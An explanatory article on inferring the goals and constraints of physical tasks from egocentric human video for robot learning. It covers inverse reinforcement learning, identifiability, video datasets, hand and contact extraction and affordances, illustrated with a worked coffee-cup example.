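# Inferring the Goals and Constraints of Physical Tasks from Video of People Acting

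## Objectives, constraints and robots that learn from video

Learning from human video is a branch of robotics in which developers train robots, wholly or partly, on recordings of people doing physical tasks. Much of the recent work uses egocentric video, which is recorded by a camera worn by the person doing the task. The robot is meant to do the task in another room and with a different body, so copying the person's movements is not enough. The developer also has to infer what the person was trying to achieve and what they were trying to avoid, neither of which is directly visible in the video.

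For example, a head-worn camera might record a person picking up a full cup of coffee at one end of a desk, carrying it around an open laptop and setting it down on a coaster in about five seconds. The movement is the easiest part to see. The fingers close on the handle, the arm lifts, swings wide and comes down, and the fingers open. The task objective is the outcome the person wanted, which is the cup standing on the coaster. The person also kept to some limits, or constraints, by holding the cup upright and never passing it over the laptop.

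The person could have used the other hand or walked around the desk, with the same goal and constraints. If someone has since moved the laptop thirty centimetres into the arm's path, a robot that copies the arm's movement exactly will carry the coffee over the keyboard.

### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the scene at one moment that affects what happens next, including where the cup, laptop and coaster are, how full the cup is, how far it tilts, and the positions of the robot's joints. A robot gets only partial observations of the state, mostly camera images and readings from its own joints, which may not show how full an opaque cup is. An *action* is one command to the motors, such as a small change in each joint angle. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

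A *reward* is a number that scores a state or an action. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over a whole attempt. A *demonstration* is one recorded performance of a task. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of rewards, and the robot learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation.

With a reward $r$ and constraints $c_1, c_2, \dots$ the robot's problem is to find the policy that does the following, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at moment $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts:

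$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to } c_i(s_t,a_t)\le 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ and } t.$$

For the coffee, $r$ could be 1 when the cup comes to rest on the coaster and 0 otherwise. The first constraint could be the tilt of the cup minus ten degrees, and the second could be a quantity that is positive whenever any part of the cup is above the laptop.

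Constraints are kept separate from the reward because a robot that is only penalised for breaking one will still break it whenever that raises its total score. Suppose delivery earns 1 point, each second loses 0.1, and each second above the laptop loses a further 0.1. The direct route takes three seconds, two of them over the laptop, and scores 0.5. The detour takes six seconds and scores 0.4, so a robot that maximises this reward is right, by that measure, to go over the laptop. Doubling the laptop penalty cuts the direct route's score to 0.3, and the robot takes the detour. But if somebody leaves a chair in the way and the detour takes eight seconds, it scores 0.2 and the robot goes over the laptop again. A constraint would rule out the direct route however long the detour took.

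Constraints are easy to lose in the usual formulation of a robot policy. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as a function of the robot's observations so far, an optional task specification (an instruction or a picture of the goal) and optional context, such as a demonstration. This function has an input for the goal but no separate one for constraints, so a constraint must come from the instruction, the demonstration or the policy's trained parameters.

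### What a video lacks

Traditional robot demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person uses controls to steer a robot through a task. The equipment records the robot's state together with the camera images (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Each training example pairs a situation with the action the robot took next, expressed for instance as joint angles. Training reduces the difference between the action the model predicts and the recorded one.

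The coffee clip has no such record. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper presenting egocentric video of skilled workers, describes its data as "action-free". Human video in general contains no motor commands because no robot performed the task. It doesn't record forces either, and Wang and colleagues note that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contact dynamics that a robot needs to carry out a task. Someone watching the clip cannot tell how hard the fingers squeezed, which matters because a grip that suits a china mug will crush a paper cup.

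Another difficulty is the *embodiment gap*, the differences in appearance, shape, strength and motion between a human body and a robot. The camera adds to it, since a camera on a person's head and one mounted on a robot view the desk from different places. The outcome of the task transfers well, because a cup on a coaster is the same result whoever puts it there, but the movement transfers badly because a two-finger gripper can't hook a handle as a hand does. Only some constraints transfer. "Keep the cup off the laptop" still applies, though a robot with a longer forearm may sweep its elbow across the screen while the cup stays clear. A steel gripper can ignore precautions that protected the person's own body, such as keeping fingers away from the hot side. The robot also needs limits that the person had no reason to show, such as a maximum grip force.

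### Three forms of an inferred objective

How a developer represents an objective inferred from the clip determines what other people can check.

The inferred objective can be a sentence. A vision-language model, which takes images or video with text and answers in text, might return "move the cup to the coaster". An evaluator can read this before any robot moves and see that it doesn't mention the laptop. It is also easy to ask ten people to describe the same clip and compare their wording with the model's. But a sentence can leave limits imprecise. "Carefully", for example, doesn't specify how far the cup may tilt. Even a correct sentence doesn't guarantee that the robot receiving it will act on it.

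A robot can learn a reward from video. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a value model on human video to estimate how close a state is to task success. They combined it with models that propose actions and predict their results, so that the system could generate and rank corrections after a failure. Success across seven real-world tasks rose from 40% to 81%. People can't read a neural network's score as they would a sentence, but they can test it on pictures that no demonstrator produced, such as a cup lying on its side on the coaster, or upright and halfway across the keyboard. If the cup above the keyboard scores higher than the same cup on its way around, because it is nearer the coaster, the reward doesn't include the limit against passing over the keyboard. A score that measures only closeness to success is prone to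 this error. Choosing the pictures is hard, since a score can be sensible on a hundred of them and wrong on the next.

The objective can also stay implicit in a policy. Wang and colleagues sort the field by what developers take from the video: demonstrations converted into the robot's format, interpretable signals (including affordances, the possible uses of an object), visual representations, or predictive models of actions and their effects. A developer can get from any of these to a working policy without writing down the objective. The evaluator can then inspect only the robot's behaviour, by moving the coaster, moving the laptop or filling the cup with dry beans, and seeing which parts of it change. This is slow, but it is the only one of the three inspections that examines what the robot does, so it is the one that reveals goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended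 goal in unfamiliar situations.

Some recent policies give evaluators a little more to examine. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, introduced in November 2026, predicts future camera images along with the robot's actions, according to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, a Chinese report on the release. An evaluator can compare the predicted images with what happens. However, a predicted image of the cup on the coaster does not identify that placement as the goal, because the image also contains incidental details such as the cup's shadow.

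Real systems often mix the forms. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The instruction is written down, but everything it omits is encoded in the policy. If an operator typed the instruction, an evaluator can read it to learn what the operator asked for, but not what the arm will do about the laptop.

### Why developers turned to human video

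Developers of language models could start from existing text. Potter, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the stock of usable quality at around 300 trillion tokens (word fragments). Robotics has no comparable public stock. Teleoperation yields data that fit the robot's real abilities, because the robot produced them, but every hour ties up a machine and a person to drive it. The operator often cannot feel the object, which hurts delicate work, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up useful. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier model for humanoid robots, also cites the cost and slowness of collecting real humanoid data as a reason for using a "data pyramid", with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and a comparatively small amount of real-robot data on top.

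Filming people is much easier to scale. *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) makes the usual case that egocentric data is cheap to collect, covers the breadth of what people do, and captures real physics. A small industry has formed around this data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reported that the startup Memories.ai was turning to gig workers with cameras, and that the company says its customers include three frontier AI labs.

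Video that is cheap to capture may still be expensive to prepare for robot training. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) relays an unnamed industry expert's estimate, given to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. If this single anonymous estimate is roughly right, most of the money goes on preparation, and preparing 100,000 hours would cost 50 to 70 million yuan.

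Collections of first-person video have grown very fast. *Ego4D* (2022), which the humanoid-training paper *λ₀* (2026) cites, gave 3,000 hours in its title. *Xperience-10M* is listed at 10,000 hours, with depth data and motion capture of the hands and whole body. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) organizes its recordings by factory and worker. Lightwheel's release holds 100,000 hours of activities from tidying to construction work. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA trained DreamDojo, a model that predicts how scenes change, on 44,000 hours of human video. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) reports the largest figure, one million hours, but mixes first-person and third-person footage.

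NVIDIA's Human-1M is also named for a million hours, but the company has opened only 100,000 hours to everyone, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) on NVIDIA's own blog. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes these as a tenth of an internal corpus, with continuous head and hand tracking and language annotations. The full set goes to partners in NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition, according to *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (凤凰网, 2026), which also mentions three synchronised camera views. An outside evaluator who wants to know what a model trained on the full corpus could have learned from it can therefore examine only about 10% of the material.

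A video dataset's advertised hours can far exceed the hours used for training. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) assembled a 50,000-hour training corpus from public collections, keeping about 40,744 of HumanNet's million hours (4%) and 7,082 hours of Lightwheel's release (7%). Footage was discarded to suit the project's purposes as well as to remove poor data, so not all of the discarded hours are bad. The finished corpus consists of 35.9 million clips, averaging about five seconds each.

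On present evidence, the extra video helps. The best-known result comes from EgoScale, which used 20,854 hours of egocentric video with estimated hand poses. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports average task completion of 0.30 after pretraining on 1,000 hours and 0.71 after 20,000. NVIDIA calls this the first scaling law for robot dexterity. Training also used about 50 hours of human data, recorded with gloves and with wrist cameras arranged as on the robot, and about 4 hours of robot data. The robot hand's joints move much like a person's, so the embodiment gap was unusually narrow, and the developers used the additional data to bridge the rest.

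GR00T 2 repeats the pattern on a larger scale. Its pretraining reportedly used about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, so human video made up 92% of the total. In a controlled comparison, a measure of progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the share of human video used grew. The target robot still needed some general motion data of its own.

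### Two questions

These figures measure whether robots finish tasks, and are much less informative about how the robots understood the tasks. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 averaged 40% success with no demonstration of the task, again by 易's account, and Docca gives 71% with one demonstration and 95% with five. The demonstrations may have made the objective clear, or the robot may already have had the objective and needed help with the movement. The averages fit both explanations. A person's behaviour is ambiguous in a similar way, since several objectives can fit one clip.

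Anyone who builds or judges such a system therefore needs to know whether current methods infer the objective well enough for the robot to still bring the cup to the coaster when the desk, the cup and the arm have all changed. They also need to know how well these methods infer the constraints, which is easier to overlook because the standard measure of success doesn't test it. A robot that carries the coffee over the laptop and happens not to spill still counts as fully successful once the cup is on the coaster, unless someone decided beforehand to count how often it crosses the laptop.

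## What a recording can and cannot settle

A person who carries coffee around a laptop two mornings in a row may be protecting the laptop, or may just always carry the cup along that side of the desk. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for weighing such explanations. It reverses reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for rewards that could explain it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with an agent that always acts optimally in a world whose workings the observer knows. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the test that any candidate reward must pass. Let $R$ list the reward for each state. Let $P_\pi$ hold the chances of moving between states under the observed policy, and $P_a$ the same chances for an agent that takes action $a$. The discount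 factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The observed policy is optimal for $R$ exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from each state if it keeps acting as observed. So the inequality requires that no other action, taken for one step, leads to a better future. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, and usually many others do too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one that favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives by the widest margin, which is a sensible way to break the tie but adds no evidence.

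### From behaviour to probabilities

Real people wobble, hesitate and take the long way round for no reason, so the test above is too strict for them. The usual repair is to assume that people mostly choose cheap paths and sometimes choose expensive ones:

$$P(\text{path}\mid\text{candidate}) \propto \exp(-\beta\times\text{cost of the path}).$$

The cost is a negative reward, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the path with the lowest cost. At $\beta=0$ every path is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the best one.

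Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this form in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over paths match the average features of the demonstrated paths, and they chose the one that adds no further preference among paths. They then fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, learning a weight for each type of road and turn. On 7,403 held-out trips, given the start and the destination, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always took the fastest route. This is good evidence that the method predicts behaviour, but weaker evidence that the fitted weights reflect the drivers' own preferences, since different weights can predict the same route.

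Where a model places the randomness in people's choices also matters. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. If drivers choose among whole routes, each route gets a third of the traffic, but if they choose at each turn, the separate route gets half. The same video can therefore support different conclusions under two plausible models.

Once each candidate explanation predicts behaviour, we can compare them using Bayes' rule. The probability of a candidate after watching a clip is proportional to its probability beforehand (the *prior*) times the probability it gave to the observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir used this to produce a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, which is more useful to an evaluator because it shows which explanations remain plausible.

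People seem to reason in a similar way, at least in simple settings. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals and asked which goal it was heading for. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal straight through the gap than when it made the same movement around a solid wall. In the maze with the gap, the dot had passed up a shorter route to that goal.

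Their best model, which allowed the dot to change its goal on the way, correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82. But a crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest step scored 0.96, so a planning model wasn't needed for most trials. The models' predictions differed mainly where the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier path was not. The experimenters also made the participants' task easier by marking the possible goals with letters, whereas the possible goals on a real desk are unmarked.

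### The cup, worked through

Suppose the straight path from the start to the coaster is 1.0 m long and passes over the laptop, while the detour is 1.4 m. Cost is length, and $\beta$ is 5 per metre. There are three candidates:

- *No constraint:* the person wants the cup on the coaster and doesn't mind passing over the laptop. The prior is 0.8.
- *Avoid the laptop:* the person wants the same outcome but never carries the cup over the laptop. The prior is 0.1.
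- *Habitual route:* the person always takes the longer path, whatever is on the desk. The prior is 0.1.

The unconstrained person takes the detour with probability

$$\frac{e^{-5\times1.4}}{e^{-5\times1.0}+e^{-5\times1.4}}\approx 0.12.$$

The other two take the detour with probability 1. After two detours the unnormalised scores are $0.8\times0.12^2\approx0.011$, 0.1 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. The last column of the table adds a third clip, in which someone has moved the laptop onto the old detour and the person goes straight.

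| Candidate | Before any clip | After one detour | After two detours | Laptop moved, person goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Avoid the laptop | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Habitual route | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0 |

Two clips are enough to make it unlikely that the person is unconstrained. But the second and third candidates predict the same detour at this desk, so each new detour multiplies both scores by 1. After a thousand mornings they are still equal, at 0.5 each. Moving the laptop separates them in one clip. If the person had instead carried the cup along the old route and over the laptop, the score for habit would have risen to 0.99.

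Moving the laptop out of the way altogether would be a worse experiment. Someone who avoids laptops and someone with no constraint would then carry the cup the same way, so the clip could be used to test for habit but not to tell those two people apart.

These numbers depend heavily on $\beta$. If it is 1 per metre instead of 5, an unconstrained person detours 40% of the time, and after the same two clips "no constraint" is still the most probable explanation, at 0.39. A developer who assumes that people are sloppier will need more footage to infer any constraint, and can't tell from the two clips which value of $\beta$ is right.

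A longer detour is also stronger evidence of a constraint. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of an intact vase in a room where someone has been walking about. Keeping the vase intact took effort, so its condition is evidence of what that person values, while dust on the vase took no effort and reveals almost nothing about their values. If the detour were 1.8 m, an unconstrained person would take it only 2% of the time, and one clip would be nearly as strong evidence as two clips of the shorter detour.

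### Ambiguity that more footage leaves in place

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is best. A constant reward is a bigger problem, because it makes all behaviour optimal and therefore fits any recording. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return such a reward unless the developer adds something to rule it out. One of its remedies is to pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline known to be much worse.

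*Potential-based shaping* is subtler. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The best behaviour stays the same. For example, if $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi$ is minus the cup's distance from the coaster, the person earns points for every centimetre the cup moves closer and loses them for every centimetre it moves away. Over a whole delivery, the points add up to the starting distance whichever route the cup took, because the intermediate terms cancel. The straight path and the detour therefore gain the same bonus, and their ranking doesn't change.

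Two learned rewards can produce identical behaviour even if one rates a cup near the coaster highly and the other rates it at zero, so an evaluator who scores still pictures with a learned reward has to allow for such differences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for a demonstrator who follows the noisy model above, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential of this kind.

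Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues generalised such observations in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They group rewards that would produce the same data, even with unlimited data, and separately group rewards that would give the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity is a problem only when rewards in one data group fall into different use groups. This is a good way to think about *identifiability*, meaning whether the data could determine the objective precisely enough for the intended use, which seldom requires the exact reward.

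Skalse and colleagues show that a perfectly optimal demonstrator leaves more undetermined than one who makes mistakes of the assumed kind. Both reveal which action is best, but the fallible one also reveals by how much, because they choose slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones. If an unconstrained person takes the detour on 12% of mornings, the odds imply that $\beta$ times the extra cost is about 2. This inference works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly.

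Video of an optimal demonstrator also barely constrains the reward in states the demonstrator never visits. For example, footage of someone who never spills doesn't show how to handle a spill.

If the robot will work in the world where the recordings took place, much of this ambiguity does not matter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward. But a robot arm learning from human video has different *dynamics*, meaning that its actions have different effects. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a reward may depend on the state an action leads to, two rewards can agree completely in the training world and disagree arbitrarily wherever the dynamics have changed. Limiting rewards to a simpler form would leave the learner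 less room for error, but the result still gives reason to doubt that a reward that explains how a hand moves will suit a gripper.

### Preferences and mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows roughly how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between a reward and behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

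Any reward then fits the recording if it is paired with a suitable planner. The person carrying coffee around the laptop might want to protect it and plan competently. They might want nothing and have a planner that produces these movements regardless. Or they might want to pour coffee into the keyboard and have a planner that reliably picks the worst available action. If each of these pairs of reward and planner reproduces the person's behaviour in every possible scene, moving the laptop won't show which pair is correct.

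Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few characters to that program, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. The pair with no wants is even simpler, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than these degenerate ones, citing how much human judgements of rationality vary. The reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language.

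Inferring goals from a recording requires an assumption about how people act on their goals, and no amount of watching can supply it. For carrying a cup, it is enough to assume that adults are quite good at this and aren't trying to ruin their laptops, which hardly anyone would dispute. Assuming competence is shakier for a novice folding a fitted sheet, whose repeated errors could look like preferences. The "habitual route" candidate raises the same problem, since it describes a person who has no constraint but plans oddly. Moving the laptop ruled it out only because the example defined the habit so narrowly. If the person habitually steered cups around laptops wherever they were, without caring about them, no rearrangement of the desk would distinguish the habit from a constraint. This might not matter much for the robot, since the safe behaviour is the same.

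### Replies to the ambiguity

One reply is to build more structure into the candidates. University of Washington (2020) course slides describe a robot task very like the cup scene, in which the arm must hold a cup upright and keep it from passing above electronics. The learner had about 95 yes-or-no features, covering distances to objects, the orientation of the gripper, and whether an object was electronic. That last feature lets a few demonstrations support a rule about electronics in general. Without it, the learner would have to express the rule through whatever happened to coincide with electronics in the recordings. The approach therefore depends on which features are listed, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that features inevitably leave out things the expert cared about. If a candidate is not listed, its prior is zero, so the learner cannot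 infer it from any amount of video.

Varied scenes help in a different way. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could set the dynamics at will would need only a small, logarithmically growing number of environments to recover an optimal agent's reward up to its units, as long as that reward isn't constant. Nobody can control the dynamics of a real desk that freely. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a more usable result for data from two or more experts who act in different environments or discount the future differently. Whether such data determine the reward up to an additive constant depends on the rank of a matrix, which a developer can calculate. Two recordings that look very different can still fail this condition if none of the differences changes the effects of the person's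 actions.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that observing several tasks can also reduce the ambiguity. If the person also steers a watering can around the laptop but passes a stack of paper straight over it, they are probably trying to keep liquid away from it. Varying the scene and task does not remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it does address the more ordinary kind, which would probably cause most wrong inferences about a cup.

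### How infants manage

Young children draw conclusions of this sort from very little evidence. Liu and Spelke (2016) cite evidence that by age five, children explain people's actions by assuming that people plan them to gain as much as possible for their effort. Two famous experiments suggest that similar reasoning begins much earlier, though psychologists disagree about both.

In Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do things with toys, such as pull apart a dumbbell while one hand kept slipping off the end. The infants never saw the intended result, but when given the toys, they completed about 80% of the intended acts, compared with 76% for infants who had seen the adult succeed and about 20% for infants who had seen no attempt. In a second experiment, infants watched either a person or a mechanical device make the motions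 of the failed pull. Six in ten pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the person, compared with one in ten after watching the device.

This result is encouraging for anyone working with video, because the infants supplied an outcome that wasn't in the recording. But Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) found that infants did about as well after only seeing the relevant parts of the toys close together, so some of the original infants may have worked out what the toys could do without working out what the adult wanted.

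Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, tested whether infants copy an odd method when the adult's circumstances explain it. 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. The researchers explained that busy hands account for the use of the forehead, so the method isn't worth copying, whereas an adult with free hands must have had some purpose in using her head. A viewer can use the same inference to distinguish a detour forced by a chair from one that the person chose.

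The sample was only 27 infants, and later researchers offered simpler explanations. Paulus and colleagues (2011) argued that infants copy what they can map onto their own movements. An infant can lean forward with hands on the table, as the free-handed adult did, but has no blanket to clutch. Beisert and colleagues (2012) proposed that the blanket distracted infants from the forehead. The selective copying seems real, but it is no longer safe to cite as proof that infants evaluate whether an action was rational.

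### Acting and teaching

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person in the video is just doing the task, but someone who knows that a learner is watching may behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share one reward that only the human knows. The paper proves that the human can do better than by acting as if alone, because a less efficient demonstration that teaches the robot more may lead to a higher total reward once the robot takes over. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that some ambiguity remains however helpful the human is, because this game has a single environment.

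*Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016) found that people act differently when they are showing a task than when they are just doing it. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Those asked to do the task mostly took efficient routes, while those asked to show it went out of their way to step on safe tiles, making it clear which colours were harmless. Even a standard algorithm designed for people who are just doing a task inferred the reward better from the routes of those showing it.

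Someone demonstrating how to move a coffee cup past a laptop might carry it right up to the laptop, stop, and swing around in a wide arc. This makes it obvious that the cup should stay away from the laptop, but an algorithm that treats the arc as ordinary carrying would infer a much larger safety margin than the person normally keeps. Footage of a factory shift and footage of a paid demonstrator call for different models of the person, even if the hand movements are nearly the same, so a dataset should record what the people on camera were told.

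### What to vary when recording

If rearranging a scene is easier than recording another demonstration, the arrangement is worth choosing carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then chooses, for each new demonstration, the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested. The method's guarantees assume that someone has already listed the right features. For a robotics lab, the paper's examples of features are the placement, mass and friction of objects.

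For the cup, the useful changes follow from the explanations still in play:

| Change between clips | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Move the laptop onto the old detour | Avoiding the laptop from habit |
| Replace the laptop with a closed notebook | Protecting electronics from avoiding any object |
| Empty the cup | Fear of a spill from a dislike of reaching over the screen |
| Move the coaster | Reaching the coaster from reaching that spot on the desk |
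| Lengthen the detour | A firm limit from a mild preference |
| Film someone else | A precaution people share from one person's routine |

The length of the detour affects how easily a mild preference can be mistaken for a firm rule. Suppose a person dislikes carrying coffee over the laptop only as much as they would dislike walking an extra metre. When the detour is 1.4 m long, they go around 95% of the time and look much like someone with a firm rule. When it is 2.5 m long, they go around only 8% of the time. A robot that learned a firm rule from the shorter detour would be too cautious at a desk with the longer one. The opposite error is worse, because a robot that learned a mild preference would carry coffee over the laptop of someone who never would.

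The changes also need to be independent of each other. If the cup is empty in every clip without a laptop, the developer can't tell whether the empty cup or the missing laptop made the person go straight. The length of existing footage is a poor guide to what it can settle. A month of one worker at one bench may contain fewer useful contrasts than an afternoon in which somebody kept moving the laptop.

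## Extracting contacts, motions and affordances from video

The coffee cup calculations assumed that the observer could measure which way the cup went. A video file holds only grids of coloured pixels, so a developer first has to find in them the cup, the hand, their paths and the moment they touched. Developers usually do this with a chain of separately trained models, and errors from each model carry over to the ones after it.

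### From pixels to a hand on a cup

First, a detector draws boxes around the hands and the object in use, such as a cup. A segmentation model then marks which pixels belong to the cup, producing a mask. The hand is the main obstacle, because it covers the cup's handle just when the developer most wants to see it.

*Point tracking* follows chosen spots on the cup from frame to frame, which shows how the cup moves and turns. When fingers hide a spot, trackers estimate its position, so that part of the path is a guess. Plain, shiny surfaces are hard to track because one patch of white china looks much like the next.

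A model recovers the hand's pose and position by fitting a 3D hand to each image. *VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) describes the pose with 96 numbers, six for the rotation of the wrist and six for each of 15 joints. A single camera leaves the hand's distance uncertain, because a small hand nearby can look the same as a large hand further away. Some methods also fill in the motion of hands that leave the picture, which may look natural but was not recorded. HaWoR, cited by Wang and colleagues, does this while also estimating how the camera moved.

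The camera's own movement must also be subtracted from the motion seen in the video. If the person turns towards the coaster while carrying the coffee, the stationary laptop slides across the image. *Structure from motion* estimates the camera's path from how stationary parts of the scene shift between frames. Oh and colleagues exclude the hands and the moving object from this estimate, since their motion would corrupt it. Small errors still add up over a clip, so the hand's estimated path can drift even when its pose is accurate in every frame. Xiao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *RoboPCA*, mostly avoid the problem by using two frames close together in time and assuming that the camera barely moved between them. This is enough to find where the hand gripped the cup, but not to follow the cup across the desk.

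Detecting contact is difficult. Two methods infer it from appearance. Oh and colleagues look for fingertips that overlap the object's mask, but a finger passing in front of a cup also overlaps its mask. Xiao and colleagues run a detector trained on hands and objects, then use Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to check the surrounding frames and discard false contacts.

Finally, the developer cuts the video into steps. Contact and release are natural places to cut, and they divide the coffee clip into reaching, carrying and letting go. In practice, the cutting is often done early. Oh and colleagues, for example, begin with the descriptions and timestamps that came with their datasets. A release doesn't prove that the person had finished, because someone who puts the cup down to answer the phone produces the same event as someone who has delivered it.

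If each of these six stages handled 95% of clips correctly, and their errors were independent, all six would be right for only $0.95^6\approx 74\%$ of clips. Wang and colleagues ask developers to report what fraction of trajectories remains usable after conversion, along with the cost of converting them. Consistent errors are worse than random ones. If a hand model always places the thumb a centimetre too low, the robot will learn to grip a centimetre too low, however many clips are added.

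### Force, slip and weight

Even a perfect version of this chain would recover only geometry. Wang and colleagues point out that without information about forces and friction, a robot can follow a path within its joint limits and still drop the object. Slip is visible only after the cup has moved in the hand, and by then the person has usually tightened their grip.

One remedy is to record touch directly. *FEEL* (Dessalene, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs egocentric video with force measurements from custom gloves. But this requires working sensors between the hand and the object for every recording, and *TouchSight* (2026) describes gloves that cover the whole palm as rare, expensive and quick to wear out. *TouchScale* (2026), the largest collection by advertised length, has 500 hours of vision and touch, while Lightwheel's release of ordinary egocentric video is 200 times as long.

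Other researchers therefore try to predict touch from the video. *EgoTac* (2026) presents a model trained on paired images and touch recordings, which can then estimate touch for existing footage that has no touch data. This is difficult because people wear gloves in the training footage but not in most other footage. *TouchSight* uses a generative video model to redraw its recordings with bare hands in new scenes while keeping the measured forces. This produced 20 hours of paired data, and the finished model needs only ordinary video from one camera.

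These predictions could help a robot choose a sensible starting grip, but they are weak evidence about one particular cup. *EgoTactile* (2026) cites earlier glove recordings in which touch provided cues to an object's weight. A model that sees only the image lacks those cues, so it can tell a full mug from an empty one only if the person moves differently, for instance by carrying the full one more slowly. If a developer then used the predicted weight to explain the slow movement, they would be using the same evidence twice.

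### What an affordance is

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word *affordance* in 1966 to describe what surroundings allow an animal to do, and developed the idea through the 1970s. For Gibson, affordances depended on the animal as well as the object. For example, an adult can sit on a ledge at adult knee height, but the same ledge blocks a toddler's way.

Roboticists use the word "affordance" more narrowly, usually to mean a region where the robot can touch an object, together with the way the object can move afterwards. For a drawer, this would be the handle and a straight pull outwards. This definition is appealing for learning from human video because both parts describe the object, so they might transfer to a robot whose arm looks nothing like a person's.

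Later systems are usually compared with VRB, which Bahl and colleagues published in 2023. It represented an affordance as one pixel for the contact and one arrow across the image for the motion that followed. According to Wang and colleagues, VRB's developers used these predictions for imitation, exploration, reaching a goal shown in a picture, and defining the actions available in reinforcement learning.

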